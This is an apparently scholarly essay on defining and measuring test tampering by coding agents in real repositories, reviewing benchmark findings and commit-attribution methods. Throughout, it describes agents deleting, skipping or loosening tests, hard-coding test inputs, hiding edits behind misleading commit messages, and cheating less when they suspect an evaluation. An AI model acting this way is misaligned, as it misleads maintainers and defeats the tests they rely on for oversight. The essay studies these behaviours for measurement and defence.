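# Measuring how often deployed coding agents tamper with tests in real repositories

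## Tests, coding agents and why tampering is suspected

Coding agents are language models that use tools in a loop to read and edit a software project's files, run commands and, often, submit the result for inclusion in the project. Developers now give them whole tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and judge the result largely by whether the project's automated tests pass. An agent can deal with a failing test by fixing the code, but it can also delete the test, disable it or loosen what it checks. Test tampering roughly means doing any of those last three things without good reason or the user's permission. Controlled experiments leave little doubt that agents sometimes tamper with tests, but how often they do it in ordinary work is much less settled.

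### A test and the code it checks

A test is a short program that runs part of another program and checks the outcome. In this Python example the first two lines are the code and the last two are the test:

```python
def discount(price, percent):
    return price - percent

def test_discount():
    assert discount(200, 10) == 180
```

The function should take ten percent off 200 and return 180, but it subtracts 10 and returns 190. The last line is an assertion, a statement that must be true or the test fails. This one fails because 190 is not 180. The oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the behaviour is right. Here it is the single assertion with its expected value; larger tests often have several assertions. A project's test suite is all of its tests.

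The proper repair changes the second line to `return price - price * percent / 100`. Someone could also get rid of the failure by deleting the test, putting a skip marker above it (an annotation that tells the test runner not to run it), replacing 180 with 190, or replacing `== 180` with `> 0`. All four edits leave the bug in place, and the suite no longer catches it. But none of them is wrong in itself. If the shop has switched to a flat discount, 190 is the right answer and the old test is out of date.

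### How a change enters a project

Most projects keep their files and their history in Git, a version control program. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gives a compact account of how it works. A commit is a snapshot of the whole repository, together with an author, a message and a pointer to the commit before it. Git does not store changes as such. It computes a patch, or diff, on demand by comparing a snapshot with its parent. For one of the bad edits above, the diff would be:

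```diff
-    assert discount(200, 10) == 180
+    assert discount(200, 10) == 190
```

The minus marks a removed line and the plus an added one. Those two lines look the same whether the shop changed its policy or an agent gave up on fixing the bug. A reader needs the commit message, the other files in the commit and any discussion around it to tell the two cases apart.

A pull request is a set of commits that a contributor proposes adding to the main version of a project. On many projects, a continuous integration service automatically builds the proposed version and runs its tests. If the tests pass and a reviewer is satisfied, a maintainer merges the commits. Continuous integration normally runs the test files from the pull request, including any edits the contributor made to them. So the broken discount function, with 190 written into its test, gets the same green tick as a real repair,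 and only someone who reads the diff will notice.

### Why an agent might change the test

Gui divides a coding agent into a language model, which takes in text and returns text, and a harness, the ordinary code around it. The harness starts a history with the task and sends it to the model along with a list of tools. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the history and sends the history back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

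Suppose the task is to fix the discount. The agent runs the test suite, and the harness adds the failure message to the history. The model might then edit the function and run the tests again, and once they pass, the agent will usually write a closing message and stop. But the same tool can also edit the test file, and either edit makes the failure message go away. Fixing the function takes no more work than tampering when the bug is easy, but when the bug is hard and several attempts have failed, changing the test may be the only way the model can find to make the tests pass.

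Training can also encourage models to tamper with tests. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earns a reward. For coding models, they often take an old bug fix from a public repository and give the model the code from before the fix, along with a description of the problem. The model earns the reward if its code passes tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. Because no human has to judge the work, the method scales, but a model can also earn the reward by passing the tests without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gui lists several known ways to do it, including modifying or deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls it almost tautological that hacks which succeed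 during training make later hacking more likely.

In many of these environments, however, the tests that set the reward are hidden from the agent, so editing the visible ones should earn nothing. For the argument to hold, either some environments must leave the graded tests within the agent's reach, or a habit learned from one shortcut must spread to others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives some evidence of spreading. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded guessing. The model then also guessed in other environments where Anthropic had not seen that fault. Those tasks involved operating a computer through its screen and had no test files, so they support this explanation of test tampering only by analogy.

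Test tampering matters more when developers review little of the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents now produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the only means of oversight. An agent with write access to the suite can alter the tests its user relies on.

### What benchmark experiments have found

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, in which tampering is easy. It uses 154 hard programming-contest problems from an existing benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Each agent received a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and could edit all four. To detect cheating, the researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and ran them afterwards, flagged every edit or deletion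 of a test file, and had language models judge the finished solution. A person then reviewed the flagged runs. In nine problems, the test cases broke the problem's own rules or rejected valid answers, so the researchers report results for these "ambiguous" problems separately from the other 145.

| Agent and model | Hard-coded test answers (145 clear problems) | Modified a test file (clear) | Deleted a test file (clear) | Hard-coded test answers (9 ambiguous problems) |
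|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 22.2% |

Only Gemini touched the test files, and only in a handful of runs. It deleted the test script after its solution had already passed, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to training that teaches the model to clean up its own scripts. The single modification followed a failed run, which the model blamed on the way the script handled input and output. The reviewers counted the edit as hacking because it also removed a time limit, but the submitted solution was correct under the original script. The edit detector caught these runs even though none of the edits covered for a wrong answer. Counts of deleted tests in public repositories can also include such harmless deletions.

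The other detectors made different mistakes. Held-out tests flagged honest solutions that missed an edge case, and failed to flag three Claude solutions that worked on the available cases without solving the general problem. The best model judges did well on the clear problems. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on those problems and caught all the examples the reviewers knew of, but there were only 12.

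Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, start from a developer's complaint that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from multi-file open-source projects, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. A "one-off" alteration changes one expected value, so a function that should return 4 must now return 5. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original assertion and adds the contrary one beside it. They told agents to put the specification first and leave the tests alone, so every pass counts as a cheat, which removes most of the need for detectors. For SWE-bench, they also ran the altered tests against the project's own fix and against unchanged code, and threw out any task where either passed.

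GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and OpenAI's o3 on 39%. These rates are for 2025 models and are now out of date, but the methods are of more lasting interest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used several methods, including writing special cases for the test inputs and creating objects that compare as equal to anything. Those two methods leave the test files untouched, so the cheating rate does not measure test tampering alone, and a search of repository history for altered tests would miss part of what this benchmark counts. Gabor and colleagues object that many of the recorded cheats consist of correcting a faulty test, which breaks the instructions but is arguably what a developer would want.

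SpecBench measures something further from test editing. Each of its 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, comes with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combine them. The score is the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Every frontier agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, and weaker models had larger gaps. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong, since an agent that doesn't cheat will also show a gap if its features fail to work together.

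Reported cheating rates for 2026 models vary widely, and none of the figures here measures test editing separately. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a set of impossible coding problems. The summary page *Reward Hacking* reports that the model hacked 37.5% of the time with no special prompt and 20.0% with a prompt against hacking, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In June the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of how long a task the model can handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how one treats the cheating. By September Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at or near the lowest rate of successful cheating in training environments among recent models. The newest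 figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which used an unfinished benchmark of environments that tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next lowest, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%.

### Why the rates do not carry over to real projects

Researchers design these tasks to tempt agents to cheat. In ImpossibleBench, an agent has no honest way to pass. In EvilGenie, Codex hard-coded answers on 0.7% of the clear problems and on four of the nine ambiguous ones. Nine problems are too few to estimate the second rate precisely, but the increase is large, and it comes from faulty tests rather than a different agent. A real project's tampering rate must therefore depend heavily on how often an agent there meets a test it cannot honestly pass, which benchmarks don't measure.

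Benchmark runs also have no user present. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but a similar change on the harder SWE-bench tasks only cut it from 66% to 54%. Real users' instructions vary widely, and so does their availability. Some are there to answer a question, while others leave the agent running overnight. Quite a few ask the agent to update the tests, in which case an edit that looks suspicious is what the user requested.

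A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. peralice added one line to a tempting task, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used only one environment, and calls it very tentative. Other observations are consistent with it. METR (2026) saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 received a high score for awareness of being tested, with little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the behaviour. If models do cheat less when they suspect a test, benchmark rates could understate cheating in deployed use, whereas everything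 said so far about temptation suggests they overstate it.

Then there is the mix of work. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one-off SWE-bench tasks and on only 2.9% of one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, with the same kind of alteration to the tests. Gui, studying a different cheat (searching a repository's history for the answer), found attempts rare on easy problems and concentrated on the hardest. Everyday maintenance includes a good deal of documentation, small fixes and new features during which no existing test ever fails. Write *q* for the share of agent tasks in which an existing test fails along the way, and *p* for the share of those in which the agent tampers. The frequency of tampering per task is then

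$$f = q \times p$$

As an illustration, if *p* is 50%, tampering occurs in 1% of tasks when *q* is 2% and in 10% when *q* is 20%. A benchmark like ImpossibleBench keeps *q* close to 1 by design and estimates *p* for its own tasks.

Monitoring of actual use produces much lower rates than benchmarks do. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored internal completions. This rate isn't comparable to a benchmark score because a single session can contain many completions, the monitor counts only what it catches, and the cases described involve evading permission checks and safety filters rather than altering tests. The low rate also doesn't mean that cheating is confined to the laboratory, since Rogero also cites evidence of it in real users' coding sessions. Neither kind of figure measures how often coding agents working on real projects get a test to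 pass by tampering with it, which is what matters to people who maintain or depend on software.

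## What counts as tampering with a test

Estimating how often agents tamper with tests requires a rule for which edits count. Counting every edit to a test file would include legitimate work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment with four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. A narrower screen found no added skip markers and no step in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the project's original tests failed.

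An edit is test tampering if it meets all three of these conditions: it weakens the test suite, no change in intended behaviour or fault in the test justifies the weakening, and the user did not authorise it. A diff is good evidence of whether the edit weakens the suite, poor evidence of whether the weakening is justified, and almost no evidence of whether the user authorised it.

### Weakening

Suppose a discount function should take ten percent off 100 and return 90, but returns 100:

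```python
def discount(price, percent):
    return price

def test_discount():
    assert discount(100, 10) == 90
```

In the earlier example, an agent can repair the function, or it can remove the failure by changing 90 to 100, deleting the test or skipping it.

To see what those last three edits have in common, consider all the wrong programs, meaning those that for some input do something the project does not intend. A test suite *S* rejects a program if at least one of its tests fails. Write *K(S)* for the set of wrong programs that *S* rejects. A change weakens the suite if

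$$K(S_{\text{before}}) \not\subseteq K(S_{\text{after}})$$

A change weakens a test suite if at least one wrong program that the old suite rejected now passes. A program is wrong if it violates the behaviour intended before the change. If the intended behaviour has since changed, the weakening may be justified, but it still counts as weakening.

| What the agent does | Outputs the test accepts for 100 and 10 | Wrong programs that now get through |
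|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function | 90 | None |
| Changes the expected value to 100 | 100 | Those that return 100 here, including the broken function |
| Deletes the test | Any | All that only this test rejected |
| Skips the test | Any | All that only this test rejected |

The changed expected value shows why the definition compares the members of the two sets and not their sizes. The edited test is as strict as the original, since each accepts only one output. It even catches a bug that the original misses, because a function that subtracts 10 instead of ten percent also returns 90 here. But the edited test accepts the function that takes nothing off, which the original rejects, and one such program is enough to meet the definition.

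*FrogNano* (Sordoni, Cui and colleagues, 2026) checked a small coding agent for reward hacking on real bug reports. Its clearest cases of weakening are removed assertions, tests that accept a strictly larger set of outputs, and edits that conceal a regression. It treats about five judgments as borderline because the agent wrote an equally strict expected value that matched its own implementation but not the reference fix. A rule that flags only more lenient tests would miss such an edit, but if the implementation is wrong, the edit counts as weakening under the *K(S)* definition, even if the agent believed the value was right.

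*S* has to mean the test suite as the project runs it, including its settings. A line in `pytest.ini`, a configuration file for a common Python test runner, can exclude a whole folder of tests, which can shrink *K(S)* even though no test file has changed. Sordoni and colleagues count a configuration edit only if it affects which tests run or how assertions behave, so adding a flag for more detailed output doesn't count.

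The number of tests is a poor guide to *K(S)*, and so is coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a test can execute a changed statement without checking what it does. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, gives an example from code that handles a mailbox. The reference tests check that deleting messages shrinks the mailbox from three messages to one, so they fail if someone replaces the function with one that does nothing. The agent's tests ran the same function but passed with both the original and the replacement. Deleting tests like the agent's would remove many lines but might lose very little.

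Deleting a test also loses nothing if the remaining tests reject the same programs. In *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications*, Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha found 518 deleted tests that had still been passing. Removing 103 of them lowered code coverage, and removing some of those 103 also lowered the mutation score, the share of small deliberate errors that the suite catches. They detected no loss from removing the other 415, which suggests that those deletions weakened the suite little or not at all, though neither measure can rule out weakening.

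A diff shows a deleted test, a new skip marker or a changed value, but not whether another test still does the same job. Nobody can list every member of *K(S)*, but one wrong program that the old suite rejects and the new suite accepts is enough to prove that a change weakened the suite. The agent's own code is the obvious candidate. It is hard to establish that this code is wrong, however, because the two suites would also disagree if the code were correct and the old test were out of date.

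### Justification

Weakening a test is justified only if the project now intends different behaviour or the test was faulty to begin with. The justification has to cover everything the change lets through. For example, a wrong number in one assertion justifies correcting that number, but not deleting the other nine assertions in the test.

Test results alone cannot show whether an edit to a test is tampering. In *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution*, Pinto, Sinha and Orso (2012) compared successive versions of six Java programs and classed a modified test as repaired if the old version failed on the new program and the new version passed. This is a reasonable way to find legitimate maintenance, but changing 90 to 100 in the discount test also meets the condition.

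Seeing which files changed doesn't help much either. *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice* (Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2017) studied failed builds in 61 Java projects where the next build passed. Code changes alone resolved 58.7% of the repeatable failures, test changes alone 19.3% and a mixture 22.0%. After dividing the mixed cases by lines changed, the paper attributed 74.1% of the failures to the code and 25.9% to the tests. This estimate is based on the assumption that a test was at fault if changing it restored the build, so a bug that a developer hid by editing the test would be counted in the 25.9%. Even so, a good share of real test failures probably do come from the tests, so an agent that never changed a test would often be wrong.

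The best evidence on why people edit tests around a bug comes from *Back to the Future! Studying Data Cleanness in Defects4J* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Defects4J is a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. The researchers traced the histories of 1,655 of its fault-triggering tests, which fail while a bug is present and pass once it is fixed. Developers created 55% of these tests after the bug was reported, modified another 22% after the report, and left 23% unchanged.

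Rafi and colleagues then sampled 300 of the new or modified tests and read the code changes, comments, commit messages, bug reports and fixes to work out the reason for each change. Two of them sorted the cases and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their published counts add up to 297:

| Reason for the change | Count |
|---|---|
| New test to reproduce the bug | 189 |
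| Expected output updated to follow a change in the code | 58 |
| New assertion | 41 |
| Test logic improved during the fix | 7 |
| Formatting or clean-up | 2 |

Of the 108 changes that remain after excluding new tests, 58 altered what the test expected. In one of them, developers of the JacksonCore library fixed a hashing function, which changed how often entries collided. A test that counted entries stored without a collision then began to fail, so the developers changed its expected count from 8524 to 8534. The edit replaces a number the program no longer produces with one it does, exactly as when an agent replaces 90 with 100. The JacksonCore edit is legitimate because the developers meant to change the hashing.

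These figures show that legitimate edits of this kind are common, but they are not evidence that illegitimate ones are rare. Defects4J includes a test only if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. A test edited to hide the bug would pass on the buggy version, so Defects4J would exclude it. The study also covers human developers in established Java projects, who may edit tests for different reasons than agents do.

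A benchmark can use a known fix, called the reference fix, to check whether a change to a test was justified. Sordoni and colleagues discuss a case in which the mathematics library SymPy raised an error when asked for the minimum of no values. The project's fix removed the error, so an agent that replaced the test for the error with a test for an infinite value had adapted the test correctly. They instructed the language model that judged the runs to read the reference fix and check whether it made the new assertion true. An ordinary repository has no reference fix when the agent does its work. Someone must infer the intended behaviour from the issue, the documentation, the commit message and whatever the maintainers do later, and sometimes these sources disagree or don't exist.

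### Authorisation

A user may ask an agent to skip a failing test so that an urgent release can go out. If the test is sound and the intended behaviour hasn't changed, skipping the test weakens the suite, but the agent did what the user asked. Users are entitled to take that risk with their own software, and counting such edits as tampering would blame the agent for their decision.

Permission to change a test depends on what the user asked for. "Update the tests for the new pricing" covers changes that follow from the new pricing, but not the removal of an unrelated failing test. "Get the build passing" is more ambiguous. Some users would accept a skipped test, but the more natural reading is that they want working software, so it seems safer not to treat the phrase as permission to weaken any test. A later merge doesn't show that the edit was permitted, because a reviewer can approve a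 pull request without noticing the edit.

Commits rarely record the user's instructions. A message such as "skip payment test as requested" is some evidence that the user asked for the change, though the agent may have written it. Session logs contain the conversation, so the judging rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers whether an agent weakened review without the user's permission. Maintainers don't need anyone else's permission to edit their own project's tests, so a comparison of agents and people based on commits has to rely mainly on whether a change weakened the test and whether it was justified.

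An edit can break an instruction without being tampering. If an agent disobeys instructions by correcting one of ImpossibleBench's altered tests, the benchmark counts the edit as cheating, but under this definition it is a repair.

### Why motive and concealment are separate

Under this definition, an agent can tamper with a test without intending to cheat or hiding what it did. There is a reasonable case for requiring both intent and concealment. "Tampering" ordinarily suggests intent, and the worry about training is that models learn to pass tests at the expense of the user's goal. An agent that misreads the specification, writes the wrong function and then "corrects" the test to match has made an honest mistake. The remedy is a clearer specification or a more capable model, whereas deliberate cheating calls for changes in training or closer monitoring. Sordoni and colleagues draw this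 distinction when they say that some of their borderline cases may be incorrect fixes rather than manipulation.

The definition of tampering should not require motive, because commits don't record it. Even a full log contains only what the model wrote, so requiring proof of intent would mean counting more tampering by an agent that explains itself than by one that makes the same edits without comment. *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, sensibly treats remarks such as "let me just make the test pass" as "supporting only, never primary" evidence. The missing check is also equally dangerous to someone who depends on the software, whatever the agent was thinking. Without a motive requirement, a tampering rate will include honest mistakes, so it should not be read as a rate of deception.

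It makes sense to record concealment as a separate property of each case. If an agent skips a test without authorisation, that is tampering even if it writes "still failing, skipped for now" in the pull request, but the maintainer can then object. It is worse if the agent writes "fixed discount calculation", because this misleads the maintainer as well as leaving them with a weaker test suite. A reader can find some evidence of concealment by comparing the description in the commit or pull request with the diff.

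### Hard cases

The most common reason for deleting a test seems to be that the code it tested was removed. Bhatta and colleagues examined 7,326 deleted tests in six Java projects and classed 91.4% as obsolete for this reason. Only 1.6% were failing tests, all of them placeholders that developers on one project had written to fail. Deleting an obsolete test technically weakens the suite, since programs without the feature can now pass, but it is justified because developers no longer intend the program to have that feature. The diff may not show this change in intention, since developers deleted 38% of the obsolete tests in a later commit than the code.

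Some obsolete tests still run. Pinto and colleagues describe one that required 2.0 and 2.00 to count as equal. The project had added that behaviour but later withdrew it because of a side effect, so the test failed and had to be deleted. The researchers checked 30 deleted tests that had failed while running and found that all were obsolete. An agent that deletes an inconvenient test would leave much the same diff, so anyone reading the diff has to check whether the project decided to withdraw the feature.

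Flaky tests pass on some runs and fail on others although nothing has changed. Labuschagne and colleagues reran 935 failed builds three times each and got inconsistent results for 12.8%, which they regard as a minimum. In one project, developers who knew that a test was flaky disabled it after its second failure. Skipping a flaky test weakens the suite, because the test may still catch some bugs, but its unreliability can justify the skip. This seems to hold only if repeated runs on unchanged code show that the test really is flaky, and if the inconsistency comes from the test rather than the program. An agent's remark that a test "looks flaky" doesn't establish either condition. If the inconsistency comes from the program, as when two operations occasionally finish in the wrong order, the test has found a bug and skipping it hides the bug.

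A skip marker can also be conditional. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes an agent that planned to skip browser tests on versions of a software toolkit where the tested feature did not work. The paper warns against confusing such changes with legitimate compatibility rules. The skip is justified only on versions where the project doesn't intend to support the feature.

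Sometimes a test's expected value is wrong. Suppose the policy is ten percent off and the test expects 95 for a price of 100. Correcting the value to 90 formally weakens the test, because it now accepts a function that subtracts a flat 10, which the faulty test had rejected by luck. Without an exception for faulty tests, the definition would count this obvious repair as tampering. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a repair agent at Meta whose developers had evaluated it only on failures that people had fixed in the source code. In production, one engineer replied to a proposed fix that the right answer was to correct a typo in the test. The developers concluded that there is no way to know in advance whether the code or the test needs changing, and gave the agent an option to edit tests.

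A test can also be faulty in less obvious ways than containing a wrong number. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that a test can reject an equally good solution because it depends on an interface or message specific to one implementation. Suppose a test requires the exact error message "invalid percentage" and the agent loosens it to accept any error. The agent has repaired the test if the project only needs an error to occur, but has weakened it without justification if other software relies on the wording.

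Snapshot tests store a program's output in a file and compare later output with it. When the output changes, a developer can usually regenerate the file with one command. This is the same as changing an expected value, possibly thousands of them at once, and *The Verification Horizon* lists snapshot updates among the signs of tampering. Regenerating the snapshot is routine after a deliberate redesign, but the new file may also record an unintended change that the redesign doesn't justify, such as a missing price. It may be that no person or agent noticed the change, which makes this perhaps the strongest example for those who would require a motive before calling an edit tampering. The diff of a text snapshot shows every changed line but not which changes were intended.

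Replacing a test with a stronger one is harmless if the new test rejects every program the old one rejected. Swapping an assertion that the discounted price is below 100 for one that it equals 90 removes a line but strengthens the suite. However, it is easy to misjudge whether a new test is stronger. Pinto and colleagues describe developers who replaced a test with what the paper calls a more sophisticated one. The old test checked that an exception, an object describing an error, kept its message. The new test checks three stored numbers but not the message. The old test still passed on the new version when the developers removed it, so the program still had the behaviour it checked. Unless another test checks the message, a program that lost it would now pass, so the replacement weakened the suite slightly. Few people would call this tampering in the everyday sense, and a study that excludes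 such small losses would need a threshold for how much weakening matters.

Agents often write a short test to reproduce a bug and delete it when they finish. If the test suite is compared at the start and end of the task, that test appears in neither version, and deleting it doesn't weaken the suite. Sordoni and colleagues likewise ignore skip markers in the agent's own scratch tests. The starting point matters for repository mining because an agent may commit the test and delete it in a later commit. The later commit then shows a deleted test, although the pull request as a whole shows no change. A test that the agent wrote in an earlier task and the project accepted is part of the suite like any other.

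An agent can also make a failing test pass without touching it, by writing code for the particular input the test uses:

```python
def discount(price, percent):
    if price == 100 and percent == 10:
        return 90
    return price
```

This function is wrong for nearly every other purchase, but the test passes. *K(S)* hasn't changed, because the suite would always have accepted this program. The agent has exploited an existing weakness, so this is gaming the test, not tampering with it. Returning an object that compares as equal to anything is also gaming, unless the agent alters the comparison code in the test framework. Real examples can be harder to spot. Sordoni and colleagues describe a patch that sent matrices with five or more rows to a different calculation, because the reported bug appeared at five rows.

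Researchers do not always separate changes to tests from code fitted to visible tests. *The Verification Horizon* puts them in different categories, but *TDFlow* (2025), which describes a system for test-driven development with agents, lists both as "test hacks". Its list includes skipped tests and loosened assertions alongside production code that reuses constants from the tests. A rate based on such a list would cover more than test tampering, as ImpossibleBench's cheating rate does.

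## Which changes count as an agent's

Measuring how often coding agents tamper with tests also requires knowing which changes agents made, and Git doesn't reliably record that. Every commit carries an author's name and email address, but Git accepts whatever is in the committer's settings, and many agents commit under the name of the developer who started them. Researchers therefore look for traces, or visible signs of an agent, such as a bot account or a line in the commit message. A trace is strong evidence that an agent took part in a change, but much weaker evidence about who wrote a particular line. The absence of a trace is poor evidence that a person worked alone.

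### Earlier research on bots

Software projects used bots long before coding agents arrived. Dependabot, for example, opens pull requests that update a project's external libraries. Bots can distort studies of human developers. In *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots* (2020), Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues repeated their earlier analysis of 188,000 pull requests and found that bots had written 20% of the comments and taken part in 31% of the pull requests.

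Dey, Mousavi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code*, combined three clues: the author's name, the wording of the commit messages, and the files and projects that the author's commits touched. The name rule looks for "bot" as a separate word, so a person called Abbot doesn't match. The wording rule puts similar messages into groups and computes

$$\text{template score} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of groups}}{\text{number of messages}}$$

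An account whose 100 messages fall into three groups scores 0.97, which suggests that a program filled in templates, while a person whose 100 messages fall into 90 groups scores 0.10. The combined method had an AUC of 0.9, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen person about 90% of the time. But Dey and colleagues found the 13,150 bots in their training data by searching for "bot" in names, so the method may do worse on bots without "bot" in their names. The amount of activity did little to distinguish bots from people, since the median bot in that set had made two commits and the median person four.

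Golzadeh and colleagues identified bots by their comments instead. At least two people read the comments from each of 5,000 accounts, with the account name hidden, and identified 527 bots. The researchers then trained a classifier on how many comments an account had written, how many were empty, and how much the rest repeated a few patterns. On 2,000 accounts held back for testing, it found 192 of the 211 bots and wrongly flagged 13 of the 1,789 people. Its recall (the share of bots it found) was 0.91, and its precision (the share of flagged accounts that were bots) was 0.94. Searching account names for "bot" would have found only 75% of the bots in the full dataset. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers had added 386 accounts to the sample by searching names for "bot" and similar strings.

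Other sources of evidence gave mixed results. *Do Bots Modify the Workflow of GitHub Teams?* (2021) reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.97 for a classifier trained on 612 hand-labelled accounts. Contributors were harder to classify from commit messages, which matter most for repository mining. *Evaluating a bot detection model on git commit messages* (Golzadeh, Decan and Mens, 2021) reports a precision of 0.77 for the comment-based model on 6,922 Git contributors. Retraining the model on commit messages raised its precision only to 0.80.

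These methods don't transfer well to coding agents, because most of them label a whole account as either a bot or a person. In the 2020 study, the researchers found 78 "mixed" accounts, whose owners let automatic tools post under their names. The researchers excluded these accounts from their dataset because neither label fitted, and when they ran the classifier on them anyway, it labelled 57 as human. Mixed accounts made up only 1.5% of the sample in 2020, but a developer who runs Claude Code or Codex today has a mixed account. Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Identifying bot activity in GitHub pull request and issue comments* (2021) by classifying single comments instead of accounts, but they had not yet extended the method to commit messages or code.

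Agents also repeat themselves less than older bots. A dependency updater sends nearly the same message each time, while a coding agent describes each change it makes, often in the project's own style. The 2020 classifier already had trouble with bots whose comments varied or copied text from people, and agents vary their wording far more.

Account names can also be deliberately misleading. Repairnator was a bot that watched for failed builds in open-source projects and proposed fixes. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (2019) reports that the bot's developers expected prejudice against machine-written patches, so they created a GitHub user called Luc Esape and presented him as an engineer in their laboratory. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (2018) reports that maintainers merged five of the bot's patches while it used a false identity. Anyone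 who counted commits by account name would have credited those five fixes to a person.

### The traces current agents leave

Coding agents are in one respect easier to find than Repairnator, since many of them sign their work by default. A commit that a developer makes with Claude Code typically has a message like this:

```text
Fix percentage discount

Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
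```

The developer is the commit's author, and the last line of the commit message names the agent as co-author. Other agents can be identified from the pull request instead. Codex puts its work on a branch (a separate line of development) whose name begins with `codex/`, and may add a label to the pull request.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) catalogued such traces in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. They read each agent's documentation, inspected repositories that used it and checked candidate rules with GitHub searches. The table shows the main traces of five widely used agents. Its column on accounts comes from Russo (2026), *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*.

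| Agent | Account that opens its pull requests | Branch prefix | Name in commits | Configuration files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The developer's | `claude/` | Claude, usually as co-author | `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/` |
| Codex | The developer's | `codex/` | Rare | `.codex/`, `AGENTS.md` (shared) |
| GitHub Copilot | A bot account | `copilot/` | Copilot or copilot-swe-agent | `copilot-instructions.md` |
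| Cursor | The developer's | `cursor/` | cursor or cursoragent | `.cursor/`, `.cursorrules` |
| Devin | A bot account | `devin/` | devin-ai-integration | None listed |

A study that searched only for co-author lines would find much of Claude Code's work but almost none of Codex's, and one that searched only for branch names would do the reverse. On 20 October 2025, GitHub searches returned about 2.7 million commits with Anthropic's no-reply address but only 20,700 pull requests from `claude/` branches. For Codex, they returned 2.1 million pull requests from `codex/` branches but only 305 commits with its email address. Robbes and colleagues warn that these counts are approximate and may include false matches.

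By February 2026 the same group had 79 rules for author names, 93 for files, 20 for branches and four for labels, covering 63 agents. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) uses these rules to label commits. A commit counts as AI-assisted if its author or message matches a rule. It also counts if it belongs to a pull request with a matching branch or label and was made by the person who opened that pull request. Without the second criterion, the method would miss nearly all of Codex's work. The group also filters out ordinary bots such as Dependabot, whose commits would otherwise be counted as human.

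### What a trace proves

Some traces concern one commit, while others concern a pull request or an entire project.

| Trace | Good evidence that | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account as author | The agent submitted the change | Whether a person directed or edited it |
| Co-author line | The agent took part in that commit | Which lines the agent wrote |
| Branch prefix or label | The agent took part in that pull request | Which commits the agent made |
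| Configuration file | Someone set up an agent for the project | Whether the agent made any given change |

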